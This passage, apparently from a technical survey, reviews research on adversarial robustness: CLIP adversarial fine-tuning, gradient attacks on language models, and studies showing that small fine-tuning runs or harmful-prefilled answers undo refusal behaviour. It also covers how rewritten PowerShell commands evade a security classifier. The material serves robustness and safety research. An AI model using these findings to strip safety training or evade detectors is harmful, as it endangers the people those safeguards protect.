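The number of units that detect a recognisable concept rose from 42 to 159. Gong and colleagues also compared each unit's responses to a set of images with a CLIP model's scores for 20,000 common English words. Fine-tuning brought the units closer to their best-matching words, and the improvement stopped at a perturbation budget of about 4/255. More units with a single recognisable meaning would be consistent with less superposition, but the study did not measure how much the features overlap. The count of concept detectors also depends on how closely a unit must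 match a concept to be included.

These gains came with lower clean accuracy. For a larger CLIP model, average zero-shot accuracy fell from 72.95% to 70.11% with a training budget of 1/255, and to 60.99% with 4/255. Under attack at 4/255, the model trained with the 4/255 budget kept 33.14% accuracy, while the original had none. The drop in clean accuracy varied widely between tasks. On satellite images, even the smallest training budget cut it from 62.65% to 31.61%.

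**Limiting the loss of clean accuracy.** FARE has no separate control over how far the vectors of clean images may drift. Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, add an explicit limit:

$$\|\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2\le\rho\,\|\phi_0(x)\|_2^2 .$$

A small second network assigns each image a weight for violations of this limit, and training raises the weight when the clean vector drifts too far. A smaller $\rho$ keeps the encoder closer to the original but makes it somewhat less robust.

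The table shows average accuracy on 13 zero-shot datasets for a small CLIP model. The attacks were the first two in AutoAttack.

| Method and training budget | Clean | Attack at 1/255 | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 54.1% | 39.4% | 26.7% | 9.4% |
| LORE, 2/255 | 57.0% | 42.5% | 29.6% | 10.8% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 44.7% | 37.2% | 30.1% | 18.2% |
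| LORE, 4/255 | 50.2% | 42.2% | 35.0% | 22.5% |

LORE improved both clean and robust accuracy over FARE at each training budget. Its advantage was largest at 4/255, where unrestricted training damages clean vectors most. LORE may update the encoder several times for each batch, so some of its advantage could come from extra training. The limit itself guarantees little, because with $\rho=0.1$, a value Khodabandeh and colleagues use in one experiment, their bound still allows the similarity between an image and a caption to change by 0.63 on a scale from −1 to 1.

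The averages also include some worthless robustness. In one of the 13 datasets, the task is to tell whether a tissue image shows cancer, and both encoders trained at 4/255 scored 50.0% on the clean images, no better than guessing. They also scored about 50% under the weaker attacks, probably because they gave nearly every image the same answer. Without this dataset, LORE's average under the strongest attack falls from 22.5% to 20.3%.

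More recent methods change the data or the text used in training. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) fine-tunes CLIP on captioned web images, which is closer to how CLIP was originally trained, and finds that keeping image vectors near the originals markedly improves clean accuracy. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) computes the attacks against richer descriptions of each class and reports a better balance between clean and robust accuracy.

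A robust image encoder does not protect CLIP when an attacker changes the text. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) therefore adversarially fine-tunes the text encoder and reports higher accuracy on news articles after an attacker changes up to five characters.

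## Fine-tuning language models

An attacker can change an image's pixels by tiny amounts, but has to add, remove or replace whole tokens (words or pieces of words) in text. Fine-tuning also matters more in language models, because most of them learn to refuse harmful requests through it, and further fine-tuning can weaken this behavior.

### Attacks on text

A language model converts each token into a vector, so it has an input gradient just as an image classifier does. But a small step along the gradient usually ends at a vector that matches no token. Gradient attacks on text therefore use the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens, then test them, keep the best, and repeat this for many rounds. Trying every combination is impossible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ ten-token sequences.

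Text also has no agreed equivalent of the 8/255 budget. Adding "not" to a film review can reverse its meaning, while adding ten meaningless tokens at the end may leave it intact. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) let the attacker append 10 or 25 tokens, depending on the attack. The design of two of their six classification tasks guaranteed that the added tokens left the correct label unchanged. For the other four, they checked a random sample by hand.

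For a text classifier, failure means a wrong label. Howe and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of correctly classified inputs that the model misclassifies after the attack. With a clean accuracy of 95% and an attack success rate of 20%, robust accuracy is 76%. For a chat model, failure can mean complying with a request that it should refuse. No simple program can check this reliably, so researchers usually have another language model judge the answers. Howe and colleagues count only requests that the model refused before the attack. Rates from studies that count all requests are not directly comparable, because the model may comply with some requests without any attack.

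### Refusal after harmless fine-tuning

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo and tested them on 330 harmful instructions. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, was enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly also weakened refusal, but less. Qi and colleagues suggested that the models might forget their safety training, or that training for helpfulness might work against harmlessness.

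Later work examines which harmless examples make a model less safe. According to *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), an earlier study found that examples whose internal representations or gradients resemble those of harmful data can do so. *Safety Offset Learning* itself studies harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses, and examines when training the model to answer them also makes it answer harmful ones. Developers have a good reason to train on such requests, so they could make a model less safe by accident.

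The length of training may matter too. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models learned a narrow task before they began to misbehave more broadly. Similarly, robust accuracy in fine-tuned image models peaked before clean accuracy did.

### Safety training and the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, offer an explanation for how easily refusal breaks. They took harmful requests $x$ with harmful answers $y$ and compared a safety-trained model with its base model at each position $t$ of the answer:

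$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big).$$

Here $\pi$ gives the probabilities for the next token, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, and the divergence is zero if both models give the same probabilities. For Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than later, which means safety training had mainly changed how answers begin.

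Two further tests support this. Starting the base Llama model's answers with a short refusal reduced its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The safety-trained models' rate rose from near zero to over 50% when their answers began with harmful text.

Ordinary safety training gives a model little practice at recovering once it has begun a harmful answer. People rarely write example answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. Reinforcement learning scores the model on its own answers, and once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening that could be penalised.

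Fine-tuning a model on answers that comply with harmful requests can quickly undo its safety training. The safety-trained model gives the opening tokens of these answers a low probability, so the loss and its gradient are largest on those tokens. In one experiment, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates. The probabilities of the first tokens changed most. Qi and colleagues also report that limiting how much those probabilities could change during fine-tuning reduced the damage. This is stronger evidence than the measured changes in probability, because it tests the suspected cause by changing it.

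Safety training in stages can strengthen a model's suppression of unsafe tokens later in an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains a model this way and reports average suppression of 9.0 at token positions 20 to 100, compared with 3.3 after standard preference training.

A model may also recognise harm without refusing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that signs of this recognition remain readable in a model's activations deep into a harmful answer, especially at the markers that open the assistant's turn. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) finds that harmless fine-tuning of audio models suppresses refusal but not the detection of harm. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) likewise argues that fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the output that turns detection into refusal. It also lists rival explanations for the loss of refusal,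 including a few unusual training examples, overly aggressive training settings and the curvature of the loss function.

### Properties of the training data

In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) looked for measurable properties of a dataset that predict how vulnerable a model will be after fine-tuning. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on six datasets, stopping each time at the same training loss. They then ran three gradient-based attacks on the fine-tuned models, using 80 harmful requests.

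| Training data | Examples | Average response, tokens | Average prompt toxicity | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | – | 18.8% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 52,002 | 56 | 0.0016 | 20.4% |
| Engineering | 1,131 | 65 | 0.0008 | 20.0% |
| Legal | 500 | 46 | 0.0007 | 21.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 476 | 105 | 0.0062 | 21.7% |
| Harmful, LLM-LAT | 4,948 | 123 | 0.0292 | 42.5% |
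| Harmful, Circuit Breaking | 4,994 | 374 | 0.0328 | 61.7% |

Training on harmful data clearly caused a large increase in successful requests. General knowledge tests would hardly have revealed it, because the most vulnerable model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 68.0% to 66.5%. The four harmless datasets added at most four successful requests out of 80 under any attack. These differences are too small to establish that legal or cybersecurity data is riskier than general instructions.

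Attacks succeeded more often after training on datasets with longer responses (a correlation of 0.71), more toxic prompts (0.71) and responses (0.70), and more varied words in prompts (0.61). They succeeded less often when responses used more varied words (−0.71) and prompts were more positive in tone (−0.66). Pandey and colleagues suggest that repetitive responses and emotionally negative prompts may help preserve safety, but this misreads the last two correlations, which link such data to more successful attacks.

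The correlations do not identify a cause. The two harmful datasets have the longest responses and the most toxic prompts, so either property could be a proxy for harmful content. Response length and word variety rank the six datasets in exactly opposite orders, so their effects cannot be separated. The reported p-values also correspond to 18 data points, presumably because each dataset is counted once per attack, but there are only six datasets.

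For each property, Pandey and colleagues then removed the 20% of examples with the most suspect values, fine-tuned the model again and ran one of the attacks. They did this for the cybersecurity dataset and for Circuit Breaking.

With the cybersecurity data, each of the six removals reduced the number of successful attacks from 18 to 17, a relative drop of 5.56%. With Circuit Breaking, removing examples by prompt sentiment reduced the number from 47 to 40, and removing examples by response length reduced it to 43. Removing examples by the variety of words in prompts had no effect.

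Pandey and colleagues do not report removing a random 20% for comparison, so some of the improvement could come from training on less harmful data or from ordinary variation between training runs. They call the findings preliminary and note that changing one property at a time may overlook confounding. The intervention makes prompt sentiment worth testing again but does not show that sentiment causes vulnerability.

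### A security model with brittle indicators

Fine-tuning can also make a text classifier easier to evade. Fetterman (2026) studied this in *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, using models that decide whether a script is malicious. The scripts were in PowerShell, a language administrators use to manage computers. Some commands are common in malicious scripts but also have legitimate uses, so a classifier has to consider the context.

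Fetterman compared Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a cybersecurity model, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general chat model used as the study's base model. Cisco, where Fetterman works, says Foundation-Sec's training covered cybersecurity in general and did not specifically target PowerShell classification. Both models descend from Llama 3.1 8B but had different instruction training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cybersecurity data.

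On 74 matched pairs of malicious and harmless scripts, Foundation-Sec was 100% accurate and Llama 95.3%. The difference was in the harmless scripts. To test robustness, Fetterman took malicious scripts that the model had classified correctly and rewrote certain commands without changing what the scripts did. Foundation-Sec missed 19 of the 153 rewritten scripts, while Llama missed none. Sixteen of the 19 misses were in four small groups in which Foundation-Sec missed every rewritten script.

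The commands resemble non-robust features, since they help predict the label on ordinary scripts but a harmless-looking edit can make them misleading. But the benchmark contains only malicious scripts, so a model that labelled every script malicious would also have no misses. Llama's errors on harmless scripts and its larger average margin for "malicious" suggest it may be biased towards that label. Testing both models at the same false-alarm rate would show how much of the difference is due to robustness.

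Changing the instructions did not solve the problem. When Fetterman told Foundation-Sec to judge a script's overall purpose, it caught all the rewrites in one group that it had previously missed. But in a different set, it missed 12 of 43 rewrites, up from 5.

Fetterman traced the decision using 293 matched pairs. Four attention heads, which gather information from other tokens, mattered most, and all four were in layer 12. Intervening on their activations reduced the average margin for "malicious" from 4.71 to 0.89 but changed the answer in only 87 pairs. The heads therefore carry much of the evidence, but the model can often reach the same answer without it. Llama used the same early attention head and also combined the evidence in layer 12, although different heads dominated there. This suggests that cybersecurity training adapted an existing circuit instead of building a new one.

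When Foundation-Sec missed a rewritten script, the layer-12 heads still responded to the malicious content. Feed-forward blocks, which transform each token's vector separately, reversed the effect of that response before layer 13. As in the audio models, the problem was detected internally, but the detection no longer determined the output.

### Flagging the risk before deployment

Fetterman proposes two checks that need only ordinary scripts and access to both models. The first is a linear probe, a simple formula that reads a quantity from a model's activations. Let $h$ be the activation vector just before layer 13 and $c$ the contribution of one important head to the "malicious" answer. Ridge regression fits

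$$\min_{w,b}\;\sum_i\big(c_i-w\cdot h_i-b\big)^2+\lambda\|w\|_2^2 ,$$

where the last term discourages large weights. A developer fits the probe on the base model, applies it to both models and compares the average result for each family of commands. A large difference means that fine-tuning has changed how the model represents that family.

On scripts left out of the fitting, the predictions correlated with the heads' actual contributions at 0.80 to 0.87. Some correlation is expected, because the heads add their outputs to the vector that the probe reads. When Fetterman used the probe to predict how much Foundation-Sec relied on the circuit for individual scripts, the correlation was only 0.41. Fetterman therefore recommends the probe for comparing families of commands, not for predicting which scripts will evade detection.

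The second check, the indicator sign test, measures what a suspicious command contributes to the answer. It replaces the command's token vectors with the average vector of the whole vocabulary and records the change in the margin $m$ for "malicious":

$$\Delta=m_{\text{without command}}-m_{\text{with command}} .$$

A negative $\Delta$ means the command pushed the model towards "malicious", and a positive one means it pushed the model away. The test flags a family if $\Delta$ is negative in the base model and positive in the fine-tuned one.

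It flagged one of the seven families, a command for fetching web content. The average change was −1.60 in Llama and +1.13 in Foundation-Sec. Foundation-Sec did miss all four scripts in which Fetterman rewrote that command in one way.

But the other 15 misses came from families the test had not flagged. Four of the seven families had at least one miss, so flagging a family at random would have been correct more than half the time. Fetterman also developed and checked the method on the same two models. The sign test may help a team decide what to examine first, but it can't justify skipping the families it doesn't flag.

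### Model size and adversarial training

Larger models are not reliably more robust. Howe and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion, to classify text. On film reviews, a gradient attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam detection, increasing the size from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters raised the attack success rate. Larger Qwen2.5 chat models resisted harmful requests better, but they had already had safety training, so size alone may not explain the result.

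Adversarial training helped more consistently. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 examples using the current model, added them to a pool, and trained on a mixture of 1,000 clean and attacked examples. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from over 90% to below 20% in five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved, whereas adversarial training of image classifiers usually lowers accuracy on clean images. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation to reach the same robustness.

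Training against the gradient attack also protected models from a weaker attack that does not use gradients. Larger models kept most of their robustness when the attacker inserted tokens near the end of the text instead of appending them, but the training did not reliably protect any model when the attacker put the tokens at the beginning.

An attacker can also spend more on computation. Let $D$ be the computation that a developer spends on adversarial training and $A$ the amount an attacker needs for a 2% success rate. For every model size tested on the spam task, the results roughly followed

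$$A\propto D^{s},\qquad s<1 .$$

If $s$ were 0.5, for example, doubling the developer's computation would increase the computation the attacker needs by a factor of only 1.4. If both sides doubled their computation, attacks would therefore succeed more often. The formula compares growth rates, not total computation. A developer trains the model once, while this attack has to run again for every input.

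Larger models took more computation to attack, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually require less computation than attack if the trend continues. The models compared had at most 12 billion parameters, and all classified text instead of answering open-ended requests. The projection also depends on attackers continuing to use the same methods, but an adaptive attack could shift the advantage to attackers without using more computation.
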